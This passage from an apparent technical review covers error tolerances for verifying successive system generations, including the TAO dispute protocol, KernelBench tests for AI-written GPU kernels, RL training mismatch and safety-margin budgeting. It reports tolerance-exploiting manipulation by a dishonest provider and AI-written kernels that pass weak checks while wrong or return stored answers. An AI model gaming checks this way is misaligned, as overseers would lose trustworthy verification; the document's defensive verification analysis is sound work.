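*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses measured differences to check whether a company that runs a neural network for a customer ran the agreed model. Different graphics processors give slightly different results for the same model, so the customer cannot require identical outputs. TAO accepts differences up to a limit for each *operator*, a single step such as a matrix multiplication.

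Each operator has two limits. The theoretical limit comes from the standard model of rounding error and the operator's actual inputs. Yao and colleagues calculate it either for the worst case or, assuming rounding errors are independent and average zero, with at least 99.93% confidence. They don't carry these limits from one operator to the next, because the total would become too loose for a deep network.

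For the empirical limit, they ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU. For every pair of GPUs, they recorded how the differences were distributed across each operator's output, from the 1st percentile to the maximum. To set the limit, they took the highest value of each percentile over all inputs and pairs and multiplied it by three. An output has to stay within the limit at every percentile, so if every number in it were off by nearly the permitted maximum, it would fail at the median even though no single number exceeded that maximum.

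A customer or anyone else who doubts a result can rerun the model and challenge it. The dispute then proceeds as follows:

1. The company divides the model into consecutive parts and publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the values that pass between them.
2. The challenger reruns the parts and picks the first one whose output exceeds the empirical limits.
3. The company divides that part again, and they repeat the process until one operator remains.
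4. If the operator's output is outside the theoretical limit, the company loses. If it is inside, a committee reruns the operator and votes according to the tighter empirical limit.

Both sides agree on the inputs to the last operator, so errors from earlier steps do not affect the verdict. For models with 1,000 to 5,000 operators, splitting into halves took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one full run of the model. In tests on one model, splitting into 12 or more parts reduced the rounds to about three. Engineers could search a chain of successors in a similar way to find the generation in which a deviation first became too large.

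The theoretical limits for the two transformer models were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the measured differences. In the language model Qwen3-8B, most measured differences were between 10^-6 and 10^-5, while most theoretical limits were between 10^-3 and 10^-2. The average difference stayed roughly level from the first operator to the last, apart from isolated spikes. The large limits therefore came mostly from worst-case assumptions rather than from drift within the network.

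A loose limit gives a dishonest company room to manipulate the result. Yao and colleagues searched for small changes to the operators' outputs that would stay within the limits but change the model's answer. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The ranges cover easier and harder target answers.

| Limit | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, worst case | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
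| Theoretical, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Empirical | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No attack succeeded, even when the empirical limits were three times larger. The limits also caused no false alarms in tests on 1,000 inputs.

These limits rest on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, so they are not certificates. A new chip or software library can produce larger differences without dishonesty, and Yao and colleagues would then update the limits. That is reasonable for a fixed model on new hardware, but if engineers recalibrated the limits on every new generation in a chain of successors, the limits would follow the drift they are supposed to detect.

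### Tolerance tests for AI-written kernels

KernelBench contains 250 tasks in which an AI system has to replace a PyTorch program with a faster one. The replacement passes if its outputs match the original's on five random inputs of one fixed size. The tolerance is 0.01, according to METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). PyTorch's own testing function is far stricter by default and allows a difference of only about 0.00001 for a 32-bit output near 1, as a post by drisspg (2025) shows.

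METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed 45 of the tasks before using the benchmark. In some, every output was smaller than the tolerance. In others, the outputs hardly changed with the input, so a kernel could have returned a stored answer. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a later version in which the benchmark's developers repaired many of the faulty tasks. They also added an option to draw test inputs from several distributions, including some with more extreme values, but left it off by default.

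Other researchers changed the tolerance or the tests. *The FM Agent* (2025) reduced the tolerance to 0.0001, which could reject some correct kernels, since a single rounding to the 16-bit format can introduce a relative error of almost 0.0005. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues, who used AI-generated test cases and concluded that KernelBench overestimated correctness on its easiest level by 31%.

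A tolerance fitted to each operation works better than one tolerance for all, though not perfectly. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, describe a later study by Sarkar that set tolerances at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the errors measured in correct kernels. This raised the share of planted faults caught from 73.2% to 82.4%, but the test also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct cases, while the old tolerances had rejected none.

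Shah and Shrestha examined 2,638 AI-written kernels from a public dataset, all of which had passed the dataset's own checks. Some of their tests need no tolerance. For example, a kernel must give exactly the same output in five identical runs, and it must return infinity or "not a number" wherever the original program does. They found that 39.5% of the kernels were wrong whatever tolerance was chosen, and that 62.1% broke at least one requirement.

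The 39.5% depends heavily on one test, which checks whether a kernel returns infinity or "not a number" where the original does. Of the 1,043 kernels in that group, 868 returned an ordinary number instead. Without this test, the share falls to 8.7%. A kernel's designer may never have intended it to handle inputs that produce these values, but a kernel that hides an invalid value can turn a visible failure during training into silent corruption of the data.

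### When the accepted kernel becomes the next reference

After each attempt, METR's kernel-writing agent picks one of the programs it has so far, taking speed into account, and starts a new attempt from it. Most models made 300 attempts per task. The agent still checks each kernel against the original program, so the last kernel in a long line of improvements has the same tolerance of 0.01 as the first.

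If each kernel had to match only the one it was built from, ten steps could change an output by 0.1. Mistakes in special cases would also become part of the standard. If an accepted kernel returned 0 where the original program returns "not a number", a successor built from it would fail for correcting the mistake.

As with the 10% rule, the permitted error can grow even when f remains the reference, if it depends on the predecessor. Hugging Face's *test flash attn*, a test file for the attention program FlashAttention-3, measures the error of the new kernel and of an ordinary PyTorch version against the same higher-precision calculation. In most settings the kernel passes if its largest error is at most twice PyTorch's, plus a small allowance. This works as long as the limit is based on PyTorch's error. If the developers instead based each limit on the last accepted kernel's error, the permitted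 error would double every time, and the brake's permitted error would exceed the margin at the fourth successor.

People can also move the limit when a program fails. One of PyTorch's tests measures the errors of compiled and uncompiled models against a 64-bit run, then compares them using a multiplier of 3. An image model called phlippe_resnet had an error of 0.00144 when compiled and 0.00036 when uncompiled, a ratio of 4. The developers then raised the tolerance for this model, as the title *Allow higher fp16 tolerance for phlippe_resnet on CUDA 12.8* indicates. The change may have been harmless, but a chain's records should show every such decision, because a later reader would otherwise see only that all the tests passed.

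### Small mismatches that disrupt training

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, and training makes the answers that earn high rewards more likely. Developers often use one program to write the answers quickly and another to recalculate the probability of each token and update the weights. Both programs use the same weights and would be the same model in exact arithmetic, but they round differently. The answers therefore come from a slightly different model than the one being updated, which biases the updates and can make training collapse.

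Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch between the training and inference programs to the bfloat16 format. They found that using float16 in both programs made training more stable and improved its results. Ordinary test scores gave little sign of the problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one model scored 62.35 in bfloat16, 63.10 in float16 and 62.42 in 32-bit arithmetic. Correcting the updates mathematically adds, by their estimate, about 25% to the computation needed for training. It also still optimises the model for the training program, although users receive answers from the inference program.

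Later experiments suggest that the format is only part of the explanation. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, kept bfloat16 and changed only whether each program was compiled. A compiler can merge several operations and keep the intermediate results in 32-bit format instead of rounding each one to bfloat16. Training was stable when both programs or neither were compiled, but when only one was compiled, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

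Ke and colleagues found three parts of the model where the training program rounded differently from the program that writes the answers, and they changed the training program to round in the same places. The table shows the average mismatch per token before training, in units of 0.0001 nats. The mismatch is how much more probable the chosen token is, on a logarithmic scale, in the program that wrote it than in the training program. RoPE is the part of the model that encodes token positions.

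| Model | Default | RoPE aligned | All three parts aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.54 | 5.10 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.45 | 7.19 | 6.77 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 3.76 | 3.42 | 3.29 |

These small numbers add up over a long answer. At 0.00065 nats per token, the total over 1,000 tokens is 0.65 nats, so the training program typically gives the whole answer about half the probability that the other program does.

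With the default settings, training collapsed in all four models that Ke and colleagues tested. Aligning RoPE alone prevented the collapse in every case and added at most about 2% to the time spent on training calculations. For Qwen3-1.7B, it reduced the initial mismatch by only 3.4%, so the size of the mismatch does not reliably predict whether training will fail. The values at the affected points were also unevenly spread between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, so their rounding errors may tend to be biased in one direction. Ke and colleagues did not establish that this bias causes the collapse.

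Making one program more accurate can increase its mismatch with the other. Using 32-bit arithmetic only in SwiGLU, one of the other two parts, moved the training program further from its partner in both Qwen3 models. An engineer who measured only the distance to f could miss this, because two programs can each be close to f and still differ too much to work together. Successors that exchange numbers with their predecessors, or train on their outputs, therefore need to be measured against both f and those predecessors.

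Differences between runs of the same program make such small changes harder to detect. *LLM-42* (2026) explains how errors arise when the order of additions depends on the batch, then spread through the layers and from one generated token to the next. *DiFR* (2025) describes kernels that keep the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels and the same model, software and chip, a second run gives exactly the same result, so any difference between S_4 and S_5 must come from the redesign.

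## Dividing the safety margin among generations

The brake example used a given margin of 0.010. In a real design, the engineers have to derive the margin from the property that must hold and then decide how much of the margin each generation may use.

### From a required property to a margin

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for requirements on behaviour over time, such as "the speed always stays below 40" or "the car eventually stops". Ordinarily such a requirement is either true or false. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives the example of a signal that must rise above 10 within 2 time units whenever it drops below −10. Two signals can both meet this requirement, one easily and the other so narrowly that a little noise would make it fail.

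The *robustness degree* of a signal that meets a requirement is its distance from the nearest signal that violates the requirement. The distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment. So if a signal's robustness degree is more than M, every signal within M of it also meets the requirement.

Finding the nearest violation directly is usually impractical. Fainekos and Pappas therefore calculate an estimate from the structure of the requirement:

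- A comparison such as x ≤ 40 gets the amount to spare, 40 − x, which is negative if the comparison fails.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "A and B" gets the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" the larger.
- "Always" gets the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" the largest.

The estimate can understate the slack but never overstates it, so it is safe to use as a margin. Suppose a signal stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move by almost 2 in either direction and still meet this requirement, but the estimate is 1 because the rules treat the two ranges separately. The estimate is exact for a signal that meets a requirement built only from comparisons, "and" and "always".

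For the brake, suppose a barrier stands just over 1 metre beyond the point where the car should stop, and the distance to the barrier must always be above zero. This distance is smallest once the car has stopped, so with f in control the robustness is just over 1 metre. The engineers need to convert this distance into a limit on command error. With the figure used earlier, a command error of 0.001 moves the stopping point by at most 0.1 metres, so errors of up to 0.010 move it by at most 1 metre, which gives M = 0.010. One run yields only one value, so M has to come from the smallest value over all the runs the car may face.

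*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) calculates such limits for systems described by differential equations. In one example, a self-driving car and a fire truck approach an intersection and must stay at least 3 metres apart for 10 seconds. The guarantee holds for any disturbance to the car's speed of up to 2.09 metres per second. In a simulation with a disturbance of 3 metres per second, the vehicles collided.

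The same system can have very different margins for different properties. An electric motor in the same paper tolerates a disturbance of 0.21 if it only has to stay in a safe region for 20 seconds, but 0.019 if it has to reach a target region between the 15th and 20th seconds. If both properties matter, the smaller figure applies. A crude analysis can also make the margin look far smaller than it is. When Das and colleagues bounded the motor's response with an older method, the 0.21 figure fell to about 2 × 10^-10.

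### Properties with no slack

If the rule were that the car must never pass the stopping point, f would obey it with zero robustness, because f stops the car exactly there. The slightest under-braking would break the rule. With no margin to divide among generations, the engineers would have to relax the rule or make f aim for an earlier point.

A requirement of exact equality leaves no safety margin to divide among generations. If two redundant controllers must give identical commands, for example, even an arbitrarily small change to the commands of only one violates the requirement. A chain of successors can preserve such a property only if every step is exact.

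A calculated margin of zero can also be an artefact of the rules used to calculate it. For example, no signal can violate the requirement that its value be either at least 0 or at most 0, yet the calculated margin for a signal at 0 is zero. Rewriting the requirement without changing its meaning may give a larger margin.

A margin on values doesn't cover delays either. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes spatial robustness, which concerns values, from temporal robustness, which concerns delays and advances. Suppose S_5 calculates the same commands as S_4 but issues them 0.1 seconds later. At 20 metres per second, the car travels an extra 2 metres before the brakes respond, but a proof that compares only the commands' values would show no difference. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) uses a distance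 that allows for small shifts in both time and value, and proves that many temporal-logic properties carry over between systems that are close by this measure.

### Equal shares for a known number of generations

Suppose the engineers plan N successors and the errors add up. S_0 has used 0.001 of the 0.01 margin, so 0.009 remains, and equal shares give each successor 0.009/N. With nine successors, each share is 0.001, the same amount S_0 used.

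Whether equal shares are also the cheapest depends on what precision costs. Often the cost rises with the logarithm of the precision, so that each halving of the tolerance adds the same amount of work. The total is then proportional to

log(1/d_1) + log(1/d_2) + … + log(1/d_N) = log(1/(d_1 × d_2 × … × d_N)).

Dividing the safety margin equally among the links requires the fewest binary digits of precision in total. The total falls as the product of the tolerances rises, and numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. For example, two links that share a margin of 0.002 equally need 19.9 digits in total, while two links with tolerances of 0.0015 and 0.0005 need 20.3.

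Compilers for quantum computers already divide error budgets in this way. An error-corrected quantum computer has a fixed set of basic operations, so the compiler must approximate other operations with sequences of basic ones. The length of a sequence typically grows with the logarithm of the precision, and the total error is at most the sum of the individual errors. *Enabling Accuracy-Aware Quantum Compilers using Symbolic Resource Estimation* (Meuli, Soeken and colleagues, 2020) describes compilers that derive formulas for a program's total error and resource use, then search for tolerances that meet an overall error limit with few resources. These compilers divide the budget within a single program, all of which is available in advance.

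Equal shares are not the best choice when some links are harder than others. If the proof for link i takes effort a_i × log(1/d_i), total effort is lowest when each share d_i is proportional to a_i. *Post-Selection-Free Quantum Automated Learning* (2026) derives this rule for dividing a permitted probability of failure among the steps of an algorithm, and the mathematics is the same. If each halving of d_i takes twice as much effort for S_3 as for any of the other eight successors, S_3 should get 0.0018 and the others 0.0009 each.

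The gain from dividing an error budget unevenly can be large. In *Improving Hardware Requirements for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing by Optimizing Error Budget Distributions*, Forster, Quetschlich and colleagues (2025) divided a permitted probability of error unevenly among three parts of each of 383 quantum circuits. Compared with equal shares, this lowered the estimated resources needed for more than 75% of the circuits. The average reduction was 15.6% and the largest was 77.7%.

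### Tighter proofs for early generations

If building each generation multiplies the inherited error by L, an early error uses more of the margin than a late one. With d_i now standing for the new error that step i adds, the recurrence gives

e_N = L^N × e_0 + L^(N−1) × d_1 + L^(N−2) × d_2 + … + d_N.

Step i therefore uses L^(N−i) × d_i of the margin, which is called its weighted share. Replacing the tolerances with weighted shares in the cost formula only adds a constant, because L and N are fixed. The earlier argument then applies to the weighted shares, so the steps should have equal weighted shares rather than equal tolerances.

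With L = 1.2 and N = 20, the tolerance for the first step must be about 32 times (1.2^19) tighter than for the last, which means 5 more binary digits of precision.

The certificate for S_0 needs a share too. In this chain, the brake's e_0 of 0.001 would grow to 0.038 by the 20th successor, almost four times the margin, even if no step added any error. Dividing the whole margin of 0.010 into 21 equal weighted shares gives these tolerances:

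| Proof | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| S_0 against f | 0.000012 |
| Step to S_1 | 0.000015 |
| Step to S_10 | 0.000077 |
| Step to S_20 | 0.00048 |

A single tolerance for all 21 proofs would have to be 0.000044. The weighted division loosens the tolerance for the last proof by a factor of almost 11 and tightens it for the first by a factor of 3.6. In total, this saves only about 17 of 304 binary digits.

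These figures assume that resource use grows logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks. Some methods need more. For instance, a stored table with one input that returns the nearest entry needs twice as many entries to halve its error. If resource use is proportional to 1/d_i, the tolerances that minimize the total make the first step only 5.7 times tighter than the last. *Licence to Bin* (2026), a paper on gravitational-wave signal analysis, derives a different division for a budget in which the squares of the errors add.

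The engineers may also care more about the slowest proof than about the total work. *Exact Quantum Algorithms for Composed Boolean Functions* (2026) handles a similar problem by giving every part of a calculation the same computing budget, so the parts hardest to make precise get the largest errors.

### When nobody knows how many generations there will be

A chain of self-designed successors may have no planned end. If L is above 1, the error inherited from S_0 will eventually exceed the margin, however tight the later tolerances are. If L is below 1, every generation can have the same tolerance indefinitely. With L = 0.8, the brake could accept a new error of 0.002 at every step, because the bound on the accumulated error never exceeds 0.002/(1 − 0.8) = 0.010.

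When the errors simply add up, the tolerances must have a finite sum, so it is not enough for them to shrink towards zero. With a tolerance of 0.001/n for the nth successor, for example, the brake's bound would still exceed the margin at the 4,550th successor.

One workable division gives the first successor half of the 0.009 and each later one half of what remains: 0.0045, 0.00225, 0.001125 and so on. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) halves a budget in the same way, but its budget is a probability of accepting a bad successor, not a distance. Shares proportional to 1/n² also work and shrink more slowly in the long run. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, or about 1.645, so the nth successor gets 0.009/(1.645n²), or roughly 0.0055/n².

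The number format sets a minimum useful tolerance under both rules. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2^-24 apart, a spacing equal to the unit roundoff, u. Different outputs in that region must differ by at least u, so once the tolerance falls below u, the chain can continue only with changes that leave those outputs identical. In 16-bit arithmetic, the minimum is 2^-11, or about 0.00049.

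For each rule, the table shows the last successor whose tolerance is at or above the floor. The final column assumes that nobody can prove a tolerance below 0.0001.

| Rule | 32-bit | 16-bit | Proofs limited to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| 1/n² | about 300 | 3 | 7 |
| Equal shares, N known | about 150,000 | 18 | 90 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, not knowing the number of generations therefore shortens the chain by a factor of about 500 under the 1/n² rule and almost 9,000 under halving. Both rules give most of the margin to the earliest successors, with three quarters going to the first two under halving and 61% to the first alone under the 1/n² rule. The 1/n² rule's large first share is also why it does worse than halving in 16-bit arithmetic.

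Engineers can recover some of the loss by roughly guessing the length of the chain. Suppose they divide half of the 0.009 equally among the first 10 successors, a quarter among the next 100, an eighth among the next 1,000, and so on. In 32-bit arithmetic this schedule works for 1,110 successors. In 16-bit arithmetic it fails at the first successor, whose tolerance of 0.00045 is below the floor.

The 32-bit and 16-bit counts are idealised because they assume that a redesign can change the output by as little as one unit in the last digit, and that somebody can prove the change is that small. Worst-case bounds are usually much larger than the real errors, so the final column is probably closer to what engineers could achieve. In that column, an unknown horizon still shortens the chain by a factor of 13 to 15.

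### Reserves for sensors and models

All these counts assume the whole margin is available for arithmetic errors. In a real car, some of that margin has to cover errors that no proof about the program can remove.

Suppose the speed sensor can be wrong by 0.1%. The error in v² is then about 0.2%, which changes the command by up to about 0.002. If x is the true situation and x' is what the sensors report,

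|S_n(x') − f(x)| ≤ |S_n(x') − f(x')| + |f(x') − f(x)| ≤ e_n + 0.002.

The sensor error counts only once, however many generations there are, because each generation takes its own readings from the sensor. A successor that replaced the sensor, or filtered its readings differently, would need a new reserve. The proofs also have to cover the reported values, so for a true speed of 40 their range must extend to 40.04.

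The model of the car can also be wrong. If a command error of 0.001 actually moves the stopping point by up to 0.125 metres instead of 0.1, a slack of 1 metre allows a margin of only 0.008. Das and colleagues similarly reduce the margin for systems that are hard to analyse exactly. They replace the system with a simpler linear one, calculate the disturbance that the linear system can tolerate, and subtract a bound on the difference between the two systems. If that bound is larger than the tolerable disturbance, the method gives no guarantee.

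With both reserves set aside, the brake has 0.010 − 0.002 − 0.002 − 0.001 = 0.005 left for its successors. That covers links of 0.001 through S_5 instead of S_9. With halving in 32-bit arithmetic, the number of generations falls only from 17 to 16.

Reserves can grow when different teams are responsible for different parts of a system. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) studies networks in which each part treats its neighbours' behaviour as an unknown disturbance. The real behaviour is at least as robust as the planned behaviour, minus the largest effect of the permitted deviations. Dividing the network into more parts leaves more behaviour unknown, so each part has to allow for larger deviations.

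The assumptions behind the reserves can also be circular. Suppose the sensor team guarantees an error of at most 0.1% if the braking is smooth, and the controller team guarantees smooth braking if the sensor error is within that limit. If the sensor is inaccurate and the braking is jerky, neither team has broken its promise. Kanno and colleagues prove that separate guarantees of this kind protect the whole system if and only if each part's requirement is strict enough to satisfy its neighbours' assumptions and the assumptions that a neighbour could break do not form a loop.

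### Unspent tolerance and restarts

If the engineers allotted 0.001 to S_1 but proved a difference of at most 0.0004, they can give the remaining 0.0006 to later successors. A small measured difference does not free any tolerance, because the difference may be larger on untested inputs. When L is above 1, tightening an early bound frees a larger amount for later steps. In the 20-step chain with L = 1.2, tightening the first step's bound by 0.00001 frees 0.00032 for the last step.

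Holding back tolerance for later generations also means more work, because a smaller error budget is harder to meet. For example, Forster and colleagues estimate that one small quantum circuit needs 112,104 physical qubits with an error budget of 0.1%, but 30,600 with a budget of 10%.

Restarting a system must not restore any of the safety margin that engineers have already used. Privacy researchers have encountered this problem in systems that answer questions about confidential data. Each answer reveals a little about the people in the data, so the system deducts an amount from a fixed privacy budget and stops answering when the budget runs out. *Elephants Do Not Forget* (2024) demonstrates an attack on a system that runs in a protected part of a processor but keeps its remaining budget in an encrypted, signed file on a server that the attacker controls. Once the budget runs out, the attacker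 restarts the system and supplies the original file. The file's signature is genuine, so the system begins answering again. *MammothDP* (2026) describes the same weakness in cloud systems and calls it a severe and practical threat.

Engineers could lose track of a chain's error budget even without an attacker. Suppose S_7 is running, with a bound of 0.008, when a failure forces the engineers to restore their records from an old backup. The backup lists 0.004, the bound for S_3. They would then approve six more links of 0.001, and the true bound would reach 0.014. They would make the same mistake if they called S_7 the "first system" of a new project and reused the old e_0 of 0.001.

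Reinstalling S_3 itself does return the bound to 0.004, because the later changes are no longer in the running program. The engineers can distinguish the two cases by storing the accumulated bound in each generation's certificate, together with a cryptographic fingerprint of the program it covers. While S_7 stays in use, only a new proof can lower its bound, most directly by re-anchoring it to f.

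## Returning to the original specification

Re-anchoring stops the bound from growing indefinitely. The engineers verify a later generation directly against f, as they did with S_0, then discard the accumulated bound and start accumulating again from the new one. For example, they might do this for every fifth brake controller, with each direct proof giving a bound of 0.001.

| Generation | Proof compares it with | Bound |
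|---|---|---|
| 0 | f | 0.001 |
| 1 | S_0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | S_1 | 0.003 |
| 3 | S_2 | 0.004 |
| 4 | S_3 | 0.005 |
| 5 | f | 0.001 |
| 6 | S_5 | 0.002 |

The bound never exceeds 0.005, half the margin, however long the chain becomes.

The proof for S_5 doesn't use any earlier proof, so a mistake in the proof for S_2 can't affect it. The S_5 proof also has its own input range. In the earlier example where the proofs for S_0 to S_3 had no distances in common, a direct proof for S_3 from 5 to 200 metres would restore the whole operating range.

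A proof can't make a controller more accurate. If S_5 really differs from f by 0.0038 at some distance, no correct proof can give a bound below 0.0038. The engineers could accept a bound of 0.004 and continue, with room for six more links instead of nine. Otherwise they have to reject S_5 and design a replacement.

### The longest safe interval

If every direct proof gives the same bound as the first, e_0, the bound after j links is e_0 + j × d. It stays within the margin as long as j is at most (M − e_0)/d, which is nine for the brake. The tenth generation needs a direct proof before it takes over, so the longest interval between direct proofs is

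k = 1 + (M − e_0)/d, rounded down.

For the brake, k is 10. With 0.004 of the margin reserved for the sensor and the model of the car, it is 6.

When errors amplify (L > 1), the earlier formula for e_n implies that the bound after j links stays within the margin as long as L^j is at most (M + c)/(e_0 + c), where c = d/(L − 1). With L = 1.2, c is 0.005, so L^j can be at most 0.015/0.006 = 2.5. Since 1.2^5 is about 2.49, five links are safe and every sixth generation needs a direct proof. With L = 2, every third generation needs one. With L = 0.8, the brake's bound levels off at 0.005, which is within the margin, so there is no deadline for a new direct proof.

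These intervals assume that each direct proof can bring the bound back to 0.001. When L is above 1, the real error may have grown along with the bound, in which case the designer has to compute the new controller from f instead of from its predecessor.

A direct proof may also take a long time, say as long as designing three generations. The engineers could start the proof for S_7 as soon as S_7 is ready and use link proofs for S_8 and S_9 in the meantime. If the direct proof succeeds before S_10 takes over, the bound for S_10 is 0.001 plus 0.001 for each of three links, or 0.004. The next direct proof is for S_14, so the delay shortens the interval between direct proofs from ten generations to seven. If the direct proof for S_7 fails, S_9 can keep running because its bound is still 0.010, but S_10 can't replace it.

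### Cheap links and expensive direct checks

With an interval of k, each group of k generations needs k − 1 link proofs and one direct proof. If a link proof costs c_link and a direct proof costs C, the average cost per generation is

c_link + (C − c_link)/k.

When link proofs take less work than direct proofs, this falls as k grows, so the longest safe interval requires the least work. Engineers can also extend the interval by proving tighter link tolerances, but each link then takes more work. The table assumes that halving a tolerance doubles the work of the proof, and that a direct proof takes 11 times as much work as a link proof with a tolerance of 0.001 (an invented figure). The links share the 0.009 that remains after e_0.

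| Direct proof for every | Link tolerance | Cost of one link | Average cost per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| generation | none needed | none | 11.0 |
| 5th generation | 0.00225 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 10th generation | 0.00100 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20th generation | 0.00047 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 50th generation | 0.00018 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

If the resources needed for a link instead rise only with the logarithm of its precision, the interval that uses the fewest resources is about 67 generations, with link tolerances of 0.00014.

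### Reusing earlier proofs

A direct proof takes less work if the engineers can reuse parts of an earlier one. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies one way of doing this. For a given set of inputs, a verifier computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. A *template* is a set of ranges at one layer for which the verifier has already proved that the rest of the network meets the requirement. If the ranges for a new set of inputs fit inside the template, the verifier can stop at that layer.

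The saving is the share of queries that match a template times the share of the work they skip, minus the work of making and searching the templates. The study's test networks had seven layers. With a template after the second layer and half the queries matching, the verifier saves 36% of its work before overhead. If only a tenth match, it saves 7%, so an overhead of 10% makes the whole process slower.

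Whether queries match a template depends largely on neurons that output zero for negative inputs. If a neuron's input could be positive or negative, the verifier has to allow for both cases and loses precision. A template that matches many queries has to include all of their uncertain neurons, and the proof fails if there are too many of these neurons. The study's tool, FastCert, samples a few queries before deciding whether to use templates and where to place them. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

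Das and colleagues reused templates on a single network, but templates can also be reused for some successors. A template depends only on the layers after it. If S_5 differs from S_0 only in the first two layers, a template after the second layer is still valid, and the engineers only have to show that the new layers' outputs fit inside it. If a later layer changes, they have to prove the template again. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier tool, FANC, that adapts templates to similar networks.

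Another approach reuses the way a verifier divided up the problem. When a verifier can't settle a question at once, it can split the question into cases, such as a neuron's input being positive or negative, and keep splitting until it can settle each one. A tool called Ivan starts from the old network's cases when the new network has the same structure and slightly different weights. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Ivan gains little because it can skip very few cases. The paper's own tool, Olive, first examines the cases most likely to contain a violation. On 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks, Olive did clearly better than Ivan where the requirement failed, but only about as well where it held. Olive would therefore help engineers reject a bad successor sooner, but re-anchoring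 a good one would take about as much computation as with Ivan.

The amount of reuse also depends on how much has changed. According to *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026), many intermediate results remain approximately valid after fine-tuning, pruning or light retraining, though the verifier has to widen or recheck them. New layers or a different activation function may leave nothing to reuse, so direct proofs probably take the most compute when a redesign changes the architecture. Frequent re-anchoring helps with smaller changes because it keeps the last verified network more similar to the new one.

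A direct proof for one network may also consist of many queries, each covering part of the input range. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) gives conditions under which a verifier can safely reuse combinations of cases it has already ruled out.

### Comparing a successor with S_0

*Differential verification* analyses two networks together and tracks the difference between them. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the advantage with two copies of the same network. Analysing each copy separately gives two ranges of possible outputs, which don't show that the outputs are equal, while tracking the difference gives exactly zero.

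The two networks needn't be consecutive generations. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) lists differential verification as suitable for any fixed pair, and Teuber and colleagues designed their version to compare a pruned and retrained network with the original. The brake's engineers could therefore keep a copy of S_0 and compare S_9 with it. If they prove a difference of at most 0.003, the bound for S_9 falls from 0.010 to 0.004 without a new proof about f. Unlike full re-anchoring, this comparison can't bring the bound below e_0. It also leaves any mistake in the certificate for S_0 in place.

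Such a proof may fail even when the two systems are close. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of one network on similar inputs. Its tool splits the problem according to whether a neuron's value is higher in one run or the other. On 817 problems involving image classifiers and aircraft collision avoidance, it outperformed tools that split on the sign of individual neurons. But it still relies on approximations and can't prove every true bound.

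### The Vancouver Stock Exchange index

In January 1982, the Vancouver Stock Exchange started a new share index at 1,000 points. A computer updated the index up to 3,000 times a day, calculating each value from the previous one and cutting off every digit beyond the third decimal place instead of rounding. A year later the index stood at 725 when it should have been 960. By November 1983 it had fallen to 524.811, and recalculating it correctly over a weekend raised it to 1,098.892.

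In *Many a nickle makes a muckle* (1985), the computer scientist Robert Floyd checked whether such small errors could explain the loss. The computer calculated the index to four decimal places, and Floyd worked out that cutting off the last digit lost an average of 0.00045 points per update. At that rate, losing the missing 574 points would take about 1.3 million updates, which is plausible for 22 months of trading.

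Each update was like a link with a tolerance of 0.001. The amplification factor was close to 1, since a trade that raised the index by 0.1% also raised the inherited error by 0.1%. The worst-case sum for 1.3 million updates is about 1,300 points. The actual loss was almost half of that because every error was in the same direction. Ordinary rounding would have removed most of the bias, but always rounding a final 5 up still gives an average error of +0.00005, which would have left the index about 64 points too high over the same period.

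Recalculating the index from share prices every evening would have kept the error below 3 points. Checking alone would only have shown that the index was too low. The exchange also had to replace the wrong value, just as the brake's engineers would have to replace a controller that had really drifted.

### Re-centring on a verified controller

Experiments with small self-modifying controllers come closest to re-anchoring a chain of successors. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) describes a quick test for changes to a controller's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The test starts from a controller that has passed a full safety check. The controller's margin m is the shortest distance between the robot and any obstacle during a fixed list of simulated journeys. So m measures the room the current controller has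 left, whereas the brake's M is measured from f.

A Lipschitz constant K limits how far the robot's path can move for a given change in the parameters. The test accepts a change if the new parameters are within a radius of

r = m/K

of the verified ones. The path then moves by less than K × r = m, so the robot can't reach an obstacle on any of those journeys.

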